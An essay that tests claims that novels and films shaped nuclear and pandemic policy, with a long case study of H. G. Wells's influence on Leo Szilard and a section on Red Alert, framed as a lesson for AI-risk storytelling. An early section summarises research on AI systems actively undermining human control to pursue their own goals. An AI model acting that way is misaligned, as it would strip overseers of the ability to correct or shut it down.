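# How fiction influenced nuclear and pandemic preparedness, and what that shows about AI

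## The claim that stories prepared people for catastrophe, and how to test it

Since the start of the nuclear age, writers, campaigners and some officials have credited particular novels and films with changing how governments and publics dealt with nuclear war and, more recently, pandemics. People who worry about advanced AI now cite those cases as a reason to make similar stories about it.

Four cases come up most often. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes atomic bombs, shortly before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) and the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), American bombers attack the Soviet Union without a president's order, and many people credit the two works with tighter control over nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about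 a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, four years before he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic, became popular again during COVID-19, and Britain's health secretary later said it had influenced the country's vaccine orders.

The claim comes in stronger and weaker versions. The boldest is probably the title of a science podcast episode, StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that advises screenwriters, makes nearly as strong a claim in *Nukes on Screen*, which credits stories like *The Day After* with having "changed President Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons" and thereby reduced the world's stock from 70,000 weapons to 12,000. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for safer technology, were more careful in March 2026, when they introduced a new documentary about AI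 in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. Harris conceded that *The Day After* was no "magic bullet" and called it an example of how a film can nudge the world. Raskin added that they had been saying for years that AI needs its own *Day After*.

That last step is an argument from precedent that stories can help with AI risk because they helped with nuclear or pandemic risk. The argument can't be stronger than its precedents, which are harder to establish than the podcast titles suggest.

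### The dangers in the stories

Most of the nuclear stories are about a weakness in deterrence, the strategy of preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to strike back after a surprise attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), a branch of the US Air Force, ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based long-range missiles. Deterrence can only influence an enemy who is deciding whether to attack. It offers no protection against accidental war, which is set off by error, false alarm or unauthorised action rather than by a deliberate national decision. Keeping forces ready to retaliate within minutes also makes accidental war more likely, because it leaves only minutes to catch a mistake. NTI identifies *On the Beach* (1959), in which fallout slowly kills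 the survivors of a nuclear war, as possibly the first Hollywood film to show the limits of deterrence.

AI risk covers a wider and less settled set of dangers. Some come from people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons. The danger that most resembles the films is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes two ways this could happen. People may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control more practically, as people losing the ability "to reliably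 direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control of AI is. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. By July *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* was describing behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem in safety testing and an early warning. In October *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but still recommended that governments keep watching for their components. In 1983 nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs worked, but film-makers who take on AI have no such agreement to build on. The producer Daniel Kwan told the Center for Humane Technology that they also have no single worst case to film.

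### Rehearsal, prediction, warning and propaganda

When people say that a story "prepared" the world for something, they usually mean rehearsal, in which people think through a danger in a story before it arrives and so respond better when it does. Someone who has watched fictional officials argue over who gets the first vaccine may answer that question sooner in a real pandemic, or notice a difficulty that others miss. Much of the evidence that people offer for rehearsal is evidence for something else.

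The evidence offered for this claim is often evidence of prediction, which only means that the story came true. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* issue on doomsday films, reports that David Kirby, a former geneticist, considers *Gattaca* (1997) eerily accurate in many respects about a society that sorts people by their genes. Even if Kirby is right, the film would be just as accurate if nobody had seen it, because accuracy depends only on how well a story matches later events.

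A warning is a story that raises alarm, so it needs an audience. The Nation (2025) asked whether *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's film about a nuclear attack in progress, would work as a warning, with the "consciousness-raising effects" of its Cold War predecessors. Those films reached people who were already afraid. But a film can alarm viewers without making them any more competent to respond.

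Propaganda, in the neutral sense, is a story made to get a policy adopted, whether or not the story is true. In *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on fiction and foreign policy, the political scientist Valerie Hudson gives August Cole and P. W. Singer's novel about a future war, *Ghost Fleet*, as an example of fiction that deliberately promotes a favoured viewpoint.

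*The Day After* is a less clear case. David Craig, who researched the film's history, told the Boston broadcaster GBH in *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that the Defense Department offered help only if the script made clear that the Soviets had started the war. The filmmakers refused because they wanted to show what would happen to ordinary Midwesterners. The Intercept (2018) reports that an anti-nuclear organisation nonetheless called the film "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". This shows how campaigners used the film, but it doesn't establish why anyone made it.

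Official labels are also weak evidence of whether a work is propaganda. In the early 1980s Reagan's Justice Department classed *If You Love This Planet*, a short documentary of a speech by the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, as "foreign propaganda". The label arguably fitted in the neutral sense of the word, since Caldicott was campaigning. Drollette treats it as attempted censorship that backfired, because the controversy drew attention to the film, which went on to win an Oscar.

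One story can be several of these things at once. *Threads*, a British film of the 1980s about nuclear war and its aftermath, has a subplot about city officials trapped in a bunker. The political scientist Dan Drezner reads it, in the same issue of the *Bulletin*, as an attack on "fantasy documents", a sociologists' term for disaster plans with no connection to reality. *Threads* was a warning for a viewer it only frightened, but it would have been a rehearsal for an emergency planner who threw out the evacuation plan after watching it.

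### Attention, belief, decision, outcome

"The film had an impact" can mean at least four things. People may think and talk about the danger more (attention). They may change their minds about how likely it is, how bad it would be or what anyone should do about it (belief). A person or an institution may then act differently (decision), and the action may change what happens (outcome). A story can have any of the earlier effects without the later ones.

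NTI's sentence about *The Day After* includes all four: a public debate, a change in Reagan's mind, the decisions, and the reduction of 58,000 weapons. The word "leading" presents the last two as results of the first two. Each causal link needs its own evidence. The last one needs a great deal, because the reduction took decades and depended on decisions in Moscow as well as Washington.

Even the first step, in which a story changes public opinion, can fail. About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, yet Craig told GBH that it produced only a "nominal shift" in public opinion, since most of the public already favoured nuclear disarmament. The political scientists Carpenter and Young similarly concluded that films about killer robots may influence their fans, but they found no measurable effect on the rest of the US population.

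Beliefs can also change without anyone acting on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to accounts of AI as a threat to human existence. Participants became more concerned about catastrophe, and their concern about AI's present harms did not fall. This result is useful to anyone who fears that talk of extinction crowds out everything else, but it is only about concern. The review points out that what institutions fund or regulate is a separate matter.

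The historical cases are most often weak at the step from one person's belief to an institution's decision. The 2019 symposium responded to an article in which the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argued that Tom Clancy's thrillers influenced the foreign-policy establishment of the Reagan and Bush years. Hudson replied in Sabaratnam and colleagues that "Reagan enjoyed Clancy's novels" is a fact about one man. To influence an administration, a story has to be familiar to most people in the discussion, or an allusion to it will persuade nobody. Hudson's example is that in 2003 the Pentagon had to hold a special showing of *The Battle of Algiers* because so few officers had heard of it.

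Outcomes are particularly hard to assess in the nuclear cases. The result people most want to credit to the films is the absence of nuclear war, which has no date to compare with a film's release.

### Four tests

An influence claim is the claim that a particular story changed what a particular person, institution or public did. Some of these claims are better supported than others, and researchers who study single cases have developed ways to tell which. The historian of ideas Hyrkkänen argues in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the search for influences, that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That is probably right if proof means certainty.

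The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave a short test for literary borrowing in *Verbal Behavior* (reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2025). One has to find a similar passage in a work the author could conceivably have read, and then show that the author was unlikely to have written the passage without having read it.

Political scientists have a fuller method, process tracing, in which they follow one case step by step and look for evidence that can distinguish between rival explanations. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) classifies tests of a claim by what passing or failing would show. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates the claim, but passing does little to prove it. If a claim passes a "smoking gun" test, that comes close to settling the matter, while failing only weakens the claim. Some evidence could in principle serve as both tests, but BetterEvaluation, a guide for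 people who assess programmes, notes that it is rarely available.

Applied to stories, this gives four tests: exposure, record, match and alternatives.

Exposure is a hoop test, meaning that the claim that a story influenced someone fails if that person did not encounter the story before acting. Skinner's "could conceivably have read" is too generous a standard for a famous film, since almost everyone could have seen it and any given official may still have missed it.

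The test of record is whether there is evidence from the time or only later recollection. A memo from the same week is worth more than an interview twenty years later, because people usually embellish an anecdote over time. Hudson goes further and doubts that public admissions of influence show much at all, given how many stories any one person knows. Daniel and Musgrave, in Sabaratnam and colleagues, argue that influence can also go unadmitted. People readily admit that they got an idea from a briefing or a respectable journal, but popular fiction is embarrassing to cite, so its influence may be large and hard to detect. They have a point, since a missing record does not refute a claim of influence. But it can't support one either, because counting silence as evidence would let anyone defend the influence of any story on any person.

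Match means that the action used something specific to the story. Countless films and most military briefings say that nuclear war would be terrible, so a leader who acts on that belief could have got it from many sources. A particular device, procedure or mistake is far better evidence, and a sufficiently odd one is about as close to proof as these cases get.

The remaining check is for alternatives, meaning whether other causes were enough without the story. An easily overlooked alternative, raised by David Sylvan, another contributor to the symposium, is that people who cite Clancy may have started reading him because they already held those beliefs, in which case the novels changed nothing. But finding another cause doesn't necessarily rule out the story's influence. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations can operate together.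 If they do, the question is what the story added, perhaps by making the decision come sooner or take a different form.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a novelist publishes a thriller in January in which a dam fails at night, the flood cuts the power, the electric sirens stay silent and a village drowns. In June the head of a regional water authority orders battery-powered sirens for the valley below a real dam. Ten years later the official tells an interviewer that the novel was the reason.

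The official recommended the book to a colleague in an email in March, which establishes exposure. If the official had first opened it in August, it could not have influenced the decision. The record is weaker evidence of influence, because the email shows only that the official read the novel, and the interview came late. A June memo with the words "we would have the same problem as in the book" would be much stronger. The decision matches the novel well, because the fictional village lacked battery power. An order for more inspections could have followed any story about a dam, or no story at all.

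Suppose someone then finds an engineers' report from April that recommends backup power for the sirens. This weakens the evidence for the novel's influence, because the detail now has two possible sources and the report might have been enough without the novel. But the specification may have come from the report and the urgency from the novel. A search through earlier reports could help to decide. If engineers had recommended backup power every year for a decade and nobody had acted, the novel would look more important.

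Collier's addendum also endorses later work that treats evidence as a matter of degree. Suppose a historian gives the influence claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before seeing either the memo or the interview. If the June memo is six times as likely to exist when the novel mattered as when it did not, the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. If the only evidence is the interview, and officials tell such stories nearly as often when the stories are false, the multiplier might be 1.5, and the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. The historian has to choose these multipliers by judgement, so the results are no more exact than the multipliers. Still, in this example, even a good anecdote should raise the historian's estimate only a little.

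Even the memo would show only that the novel influenced a decision. If the dam holds for the next fifty years, the sirens will never sound, and there will be no outcome to credit to the novel or the engineers.

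## H. G. Wells, Leo Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction

The claimed link between *The World Set Free* and the atomic bomb is the oldest of the four cases and involves the smallest audience, a single reader named Leo Szilard. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, supposedly understood what a nuclear chain reaction would do to the world years before anyone could make one, because he had read about it in the novel. If that is right, a story can show an expert what a discovery would mean while there is still time to choose how to respond.

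### From a Glasgow lecture hall to the bombs of 1956

Wells got his science from the chemist Frederick Soddy. In 1902 and 1903 Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had proposed that radium gives off energy because its atoms are breaking up by themselves. Early in 1908 Soddy gave six free public lectures on the subject at the University of Glasgow, which he published a year later as *The Interpretation of Radium* (Soddy, 1909). In it he compared atoms to bricks that an architect has always built with and that turn out to be an explosive far stronger than dynamite. The eleventh chapter is about the energy stored in a pound of uranium, and transmutation (changing one element into another) as the way to release it. Soddy compared this problem to the one early humans faced in learning to light a fire.

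Wells (1914), in *The World Set Free*, took over nearly all of this and acknowledged his debt to Soddy's eleventh chapter in the dedication. In the novel, a professor called Rufus shows an Edinburgh lecture audience a bottle holding fourteen ounces of uranium and says it contains as much energy as 160 tons of coal. He likens atoms to bricks that turn out to be treasure boxes and, like Soddy, compares radioactivity with fire before people learned to make it. The printed acknowledgement and borrowed images make Soddy's influence on Wells unusually well documented. Scientists were talking about releasing the atom's energy before novelists were, so a physicist of Szilard's generation could have found the idea outside fiction.

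In the story, a chemist named Holsten discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933 by making a speck of bismuth disintegrate. Twenty years later atomic engines come into use, coal and oil lose their value, and millions of people lose their jobs. War follows in 1956. Airmen destroy the great cities with atomic bombs, and the survivors set up a world government, which was the part Wells cared about. In a 1921 preface he admitted that he had got far more wrong than right, and defended only the book's thesis that science had made a world of separate sovereign states too dangerous to keep.

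Wells's bomb is a black sphere two feet across, made of an invented element called Carolinum. An airman bites a small celluloid stud to let in the air and heaves the bomb over the side of the aeroplane. The air activates a coating called the "inducive", which makes the outer layer of Carolinum radioactive. That layer releases more inducive, and the process spreads inwards. The bomb melts into the ground and erupts like a small volcano for weeks, months or years. Carolinum has a half-life of 17 days, meaning that it gives out half its remaining energy every 17 days. At that rate even a fully active bomb would release only about one two-millionth of its energy in the first second.

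A real fission bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells's self-feeding inducive is the nearest thing in the novel to a chain reaction, but he could not have known about the neutron, the uncharged particle that sustains the chain reaction in a real bomb, because physicists did not discover it until 1932. He described the aftermath more accurately, with bomb sites that still give off "inconvenient rays" long after the war.

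### What Szilard remembered

Most of what we know about Szilard's reading of Wells comes from Szilard himself. Around 1960 his wife recorded him telling visitors about his life, and she published the transcripts after his death. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled reading *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932, before he began working in nuclear physics. It made a great impression on him, but he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction", and it didn't make him wonder whether such things could happen.

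In the same year Szilard talked with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who had bought the German rights to Wells's books. Mandl thought that people need danger and would go on fighting wars until they found a heroic substitute, such as leaving the Earth. Szilard answered that if he ever came to believe this, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take anyone out of the solar system. This seems slightly at odds with his statement that the novel had not set him thinking. Atomic energy was evidently on his mind in 1932, though the idea could have come from Wells, Mandl or his fellow physicists.

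Szilard left Germany in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler took power, and settled in London. On 11 September Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and thought about it as he walked around the city. He recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row at a traffic light when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

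Wells's Holsten also makes his discovery in 1933, while living alone in Bloomsbury, the part of London where Szilard was crossing the road when he thought of the chain reaction. This is a coincidence and not evidence of influence, since Szilard didn't choose when or where the idea would come to him. If anything, it is a reason to be careful with his recollections. Szilard told his interviewers that artificial radioactivity was discovered in 1933, as in the novel, but Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced it in 1934. The error is small, but it makes the history match the novel more closely. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy who writes the blog Restricted Data, mentions that the exact date of Szilard's idea is also disputed.

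### Eighty-one doublings

The nucleus of an atom has a positive electric charge, so it repels other positively charged particles. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter the nucleus. If it splits the nucleus, releasing energy and two more neutrons, and each of those splits another nucleus, the number of nuclei splitting doubles at each step. It passes a thousand after ten doublings and a million after twenty.

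A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei (1,000 grams divided by 235 grams per mole, times 6.02 × 10²³ nuclei per mole). Since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, it takes only about 81 doublings to reach that number. Each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second. After 60 doublings, fewer than one nucleus in a million has split, so almost all the energy comes from the last 21.

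Whether a chain reaction continues depends on how many of the neutrons from each split cause another. If the average is exactly one, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a power station. If it is 0.9, a reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons will probably have died out after 81 steps. Uranium-235 releases about two and a half neutrons per split, more than the one needed, but many escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the mass at which the reaction just sustains itself. A bare one-kilogram lump is well below it, and the kilogram is used here only as an example for counting.

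Szilard had the outline of this in the autumn of 1933, without an element that would do it. None of it is in Wells.

### Wells's pages in the post

On 12 March 1934 Szilard began filing British patent applications on his nuclear ideas. Five days later he sent a novel by Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company, which was separate from the American company of that name. The covering letter survives in Szilard's correspondence with the company (1934) and is the best evidence from the time that the novel mattered to him.

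Szilard recommended the opening of the first chapter, where Holsten makes his discovery, and remarked on how early Wells had written it. He wrote that it was all moonshine, of course, but that for industry the writers' forecast "may prove to be more accurate than the forecast of the scientists". He granted that the physicists had conclusive arguments against new sources of energy, but thought they might be missing the point.

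The letter proves that Szilard had the novel within about six months of his idea and connected it with his own work. Its joke about moonshine also supports the rest of his story, because it shows that Rutherford's remark was still on his mind. But the letter can't prove that he had read the book before September 1933. The only evidence for that is his own recollection. *Listening to the Dolphins* (Holaday, 2018), an essay on Szilard's fiction, draws on William Lanouette's biography to date the reading to "around 1933". Szilard's memory of reading the book in Berlin is specific enough that he probably did read it first, but the order remains unproven by a strict standard of exposure.

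Szilard also wrote the letter to win an industrialist's backing, so he pointed Hirst to the pages about a new source of power. The atomic bombs come a chapter later, among the parts of the book that he told Hirst were rather boring. He may have been tactful, since describing the destruction of Paris was unlikely to help him raise money for an engine. Still, the letter is the only document from the time that ties Szilard to the novel, and it discusses industry without mentioning war.

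The company rejected Szilard's pitch. In July its research laboratories examined one of his patent applications, for making artificial substitutes for radium, and told him it contained nothing really new and had no practical value. He replied that their estimate of its efficiency was wrong by a factor of at least ten million. In October they apologised for a mistake about who had discovered what, but stood by their decision. There is no sign that Wells's pages, if Hirst read them, affected what the company did.

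### The secret patent

Szilard recalled that he wanted to keep his chain-reaction patent secret because he knew what it would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". British law allowed a secret patent only if the inventor assigned it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty without payment. The authorities sealed it in 1936 and did not publish it until 1949.

The influence claim rests mostly on that sentence about Wells, which Szilard said about 25 years later. When he explained the secrecy in a 1957 letter, he gave only the plainer reason that a chain reaction could cause violent explosions. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the physicists' attempts at secrecy, quotes a similar warning from the 1930s, in which Szilard told the British government about "explosive bodies" thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Szilard's fear of a bomb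 is therefore documented from the time, but the only evidence that it came from Wells is his own later statement.

Historians disagree about whether the patent described anything that could explode. On Restricted Data, Wellerstein calls the published version "a confused mess". Szilard's main scheme was a chain of two alternating reactions. A carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, then a beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and emits another pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the chain doesn't grow, and physicists had no evidence that such pairs existed. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might emit two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed. That would double the number of neutrons at each step, but the reaction uses more energy than it releases. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described no bomb and hardly even a reactor, and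 that a sensible person in 1934 could have taken Szilard for a crank.

Gene Dannen, a Szilard researcher, objected in the comments. He argued that Szilard's error about beryllium came from other people's measurements, because the atomic masses published in 1934 implied that the reaction would release energy. Szilard had also named three likely elements, including uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction. Dannen argued that Szilard's colleagues had not read his patent applications and dismissed him because they believed atomic energy was impossible. He also quoted Szilard's statement that if the material was thicker than a critical value, "I can produce an explosion." Wellerstein replied that Dannen was picking the correct pieces out of a "swamp of wrongness". Szilard had suspected uranium because it emits alpha particles, which does not indicate that an element can sustain a chain reaction.

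Wellerstein has the stronger argument about the physics, since nothing in the patent would have worked. But Dannen's quotation matters more for whether Wells influenced Szilard. It shows that Szilard expected a bomb whether or not his design could produce one, and Wellerstein accepts that he may have. He had little reason from the physics of 1934 to be so sure, but someone who had already read about atomic war might well have been.

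Szilard's aim in keeping the patent secret is also unclear. Katja Grace investigated the case for MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know whether Szilard's foresight had helped. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein told her that Szilard was mainly trying to get the attention of British officials, because a secret military patent would force technical and security staff to look at the idea and perhaps fund research. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced the results in 2015, Grace could not determine whether Szilard meant to hide nuclear technology or to alert the military, and found that the patent "did neither". It stayed secret for about fifteen years, but other physicists arrived at the chain reaction without it, and the Admiralty did nothing with it.

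Szilard's letters suggest that secrecy was at least one of his aims. Weart reports that in 1935 Szilard told a professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he had taken out patents to make money.

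### Fission and the failure to keep it quiet

Szilard kept looking for his element, with little help. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise £2,000 for him to test all 92 elements but failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he might get the money in Russia but never in England. In 1938 Szilard's experiments on indium, another candidate, also failed. On 21 December, after five years of bad results, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

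In Germany that same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Szilard the news in Princeton in January 1939. Szilard saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons, and everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real" to him. On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty, asking it to reinstate the patent.

Szilard then tried to stop physicists from publishing anything that would help Germany make a bomb. His first obstacle was Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing the danger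 down, while he thought they should assume the worst.

In March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi's group found them too. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. In France, however, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had already reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons. No one had yet published how many it releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

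By early April, Weart found, Szilard and his friends had promises of support from physicists in Britain and America and from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The French were the last major holdouts. They had heard of the plan almost only through messages from a couple of refugees loosely attached to Columbia's physics department, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. A misleading news release had also convinced them that the American press already had the story. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly approached their governments, and both countries began official uranium research. Weart judged that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

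Secrecy worked better the following year. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design, and Columbia withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was screening papers on fission before publication. Grace concluded, according to MIRI's summary, that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

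### What the novel contributed

Wells gave Szilard little or no physics. Szilard himself denied that the physics came from Wells, and the chain reaction uses nothing specific to the novel. The discovery of the neutron and Rutherford's challenge are enough to explain the idea. At most, Wells may have made Szilard readier to doubt Rutherford, since Szilard's letter to Hirst contrasts the writers' forecast with the scientists'. But Rutherford was himself arguing against people who hoped for atomic power, so Szilard could have learned of such hopes without the novel.

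Wells probably did affect Szilard's sense of the stakes. In his 1934 letter, Szilard used the book to think about what nuclear physics might do to industry, and in 1935 he was worrying about an industrial revolution and a disaster, the two halves of Wells's plot. A physicist could have worked out the size of the explosion without the novel. According to one account that Weart cites, Fermi estimated in 1939 how large a hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. But that was after the discovery of fission, and Szilard was warning people about four years before it. If the novel made a difference, it probably made him worry sooner.

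Szilard's own testimony calls for some care, because he had reason to think well of what fiction can do. In 1960, around the time of the recordings, he was also dictating "The Voice of the Dolphins", a story about how the world avoids nuclear war. Holaday quotes his vow about the public that had ignored his arguments: "If they cannot take it straight, they will get it in fiction." But he gave Wells no credit for the chain reaction, even though that would have made a better story, and this makes the credit he did give more believable.

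It's harder to decide whether the secrecy came from the novel. On the night after his discovery, Wells's Holsten walks through London feeling like someone who has handed a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery. He has a vague idea that he shouldn't publish, and that "some secret association of wise men" should look after his work until the world is ready for it. Szilard's conspiracy of scientists looks very much like this, and the idea is unusual enough to count as a match. But if Szilard got his plan from the novel, he adopted a course that Holsten decides against, on the grounds that somebody else would make the discovery within twenty years even if he burned his papers.

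Szilard may also have got the idea elsewhere. Holaday describes the "Bund" he imagined, a group of highly intelligent people who would quietly guide world politics, and reports that he went to see Wells in London with world government on his mind as much as physics. By 1939, people could also see the case for secrecy without having read a novel. Victor Weisskopf, who helped Szilard approach the French, explained the campaign for secrecy by saying that they were "very much afraid of the Nazis".

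### How foresight can hasten a danger

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they went to ask Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians. Szilard also needed about $35,000 for graphite and uranium for his next experiments, which neither the Army nor the Navy would fund, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. The plan became a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August. Szilard had hidden his patent for fear of atomic war, but he now urged the US government towards the bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He then worked with Fermi on the first nuclear reactor, which they completed in 1942.

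How much Szilard sped up the bomb depends on how much the Einstein letter mattered. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* follows the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein disagreed in the interview with Grace. He said the letter produced a small committee that paid for modest experiments, and that the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Grace's report also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. If they are right, Szilard bears less responsibility for the bomb than the usual account suggests, but his foresight also achieved less. Anyone who uses the Einstein letter to credit Wells's novel with helping to defeat Germany's bomb project would also have to count Hiroshima among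 the novel's effects.

Szilard might have hastened the bomb far more if people had listened to him earlier. Dannen argues on Restricted Data that if Szilard had tested uranium in the mid-1930s, he would have found its neutrons, because he was looking for them when nobody else was. Wellerstein is less confident, since Szilard was not an especially gifted experimenter and planned to start with other elements. If Weizmann had found the £2,000 and the search had succeeded, governments would have learned about fission several years before the war, and Szilard would have first tried to keep it secret among British physicists who found secrecy alien. The people who turned him down may have done more to delay the bomb than his secret patent did. According to Physics World, Szilard was later glad that he had not started the search in Britain, because Germany might then have had the bomb first.

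## Red Alert and the study of accidental nuclear war

The 1958 thriller *Red Alert* gave Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy, a scenario detailed enough to check. Wells had given Szilard a warning, but no such scenario. Schelling read the novel as a case study, asking at each step what would have stopped the war. By then strategists had written a great deal about deterring a deliberate attack, but much less about how an accidental war would start.

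### The general's plan

Peter George, a British air force intelligence officer, published *Red Alert* under the name Peter Bryant. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009), a set of classroom notes on *Dr. Strangelove*, traces the idea to George's time at an American air base in Britain. A bomber roared overhead and shook a coffee cup off its perch. Someone remarked that this was how World War III would start, and George wrote the book in three weeks.

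In the novel, Brigadier General Quinten commands a SAC bomber base in Texas. He is dying, and he believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that America will fight it at a terrible disadvantage unless it strikes first. A contingency plan, Wing Attack Plan R, lets a commander at his level order retaliation if a Soviet attack has wiped out the government. The plan is meant to strengthen deterrence, because the Soviets couldn't escape retaliation by destroying Washington. Quinten invokes it while Washington is intact. He sends a wing of B-52s, each carrying two nuclear weapons, and he alone knows the code that would recall them. He is counting on the president to conclude that war has begun and that the rest of SAC should follow.

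Instead the president helps the Soviets intercept the bombers. They shoot down two and damage a third, the *Alabama Angel*. Quinten kills himself before anyone can question him, but his executive officer works out the recall code from doodles on Quinten's desk pad, and the surviving bombers turn back minutes from their targets. The *Alabama Angel* flies on because its damaged radio can't receive the order. To prevent full retaliation, the president offers the Soviet premier the right to destroy Atlantic City, New Jersey, in exchange for the city the bomber is about to hit. The bomber comes down before it reaches the target, so the premier never has to take up the offer.

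The publisher Open Road Media describes Quinten, the general in *Red Alert*, as having a paranoid delusion. Schelling saw him as "really sophisticated", with a plan that followed sensibly from his beliefs, and this reading made the book more useful to Schelling. A safeguard is much harder to design if it must also stop people who are not obviously mad.

### What Schelling found in the novel

Schelling (1960) began *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, by complaining that analysts had left accidental war to the novelists. He reviewed three novels. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* and Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon* are mainly about the aftermath of nuclear war, so they can be vague about how it starts. In Shute's novel the Albanians bomb Naples, somebody bombs Tel Aviv, and the war spreads from there. Schelling wrote that *Red Alert*, by contrast, "exceeds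 in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start".

Schelling was impressed that George could invent so plausible a way through a system designed to prevent accidental nuclear war. He compared *Red Alert* to a good mystery, in which the author makes the problem hard and then solves it. He did not mean that the book was accurate; he supposed that George had invented the crucial details of the American system, and didn't mind. Terry Southern, who worked on the screenplay of *Dr. Strangelove*, later maintained that George could reveal real details because British secrecy rules were looser.

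Schelling thought the ending deserved the most attention, though he found its details less plausible than the rest. In the last chapters, two governments bargain while the bombers are still flying, and he knew of nothing else like it. He complained that public discussion of nuclear war had covered strategy before a war but not at the brink of one. He wanted to know what, other than luck, determines whether an accident leads to war.

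### What he added

Schelling answered that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can only trigger a decision, so preventing accidental war requires both preventing accidents and making sure that a leader alarmed by something on a radar screen still has good reason to wait.

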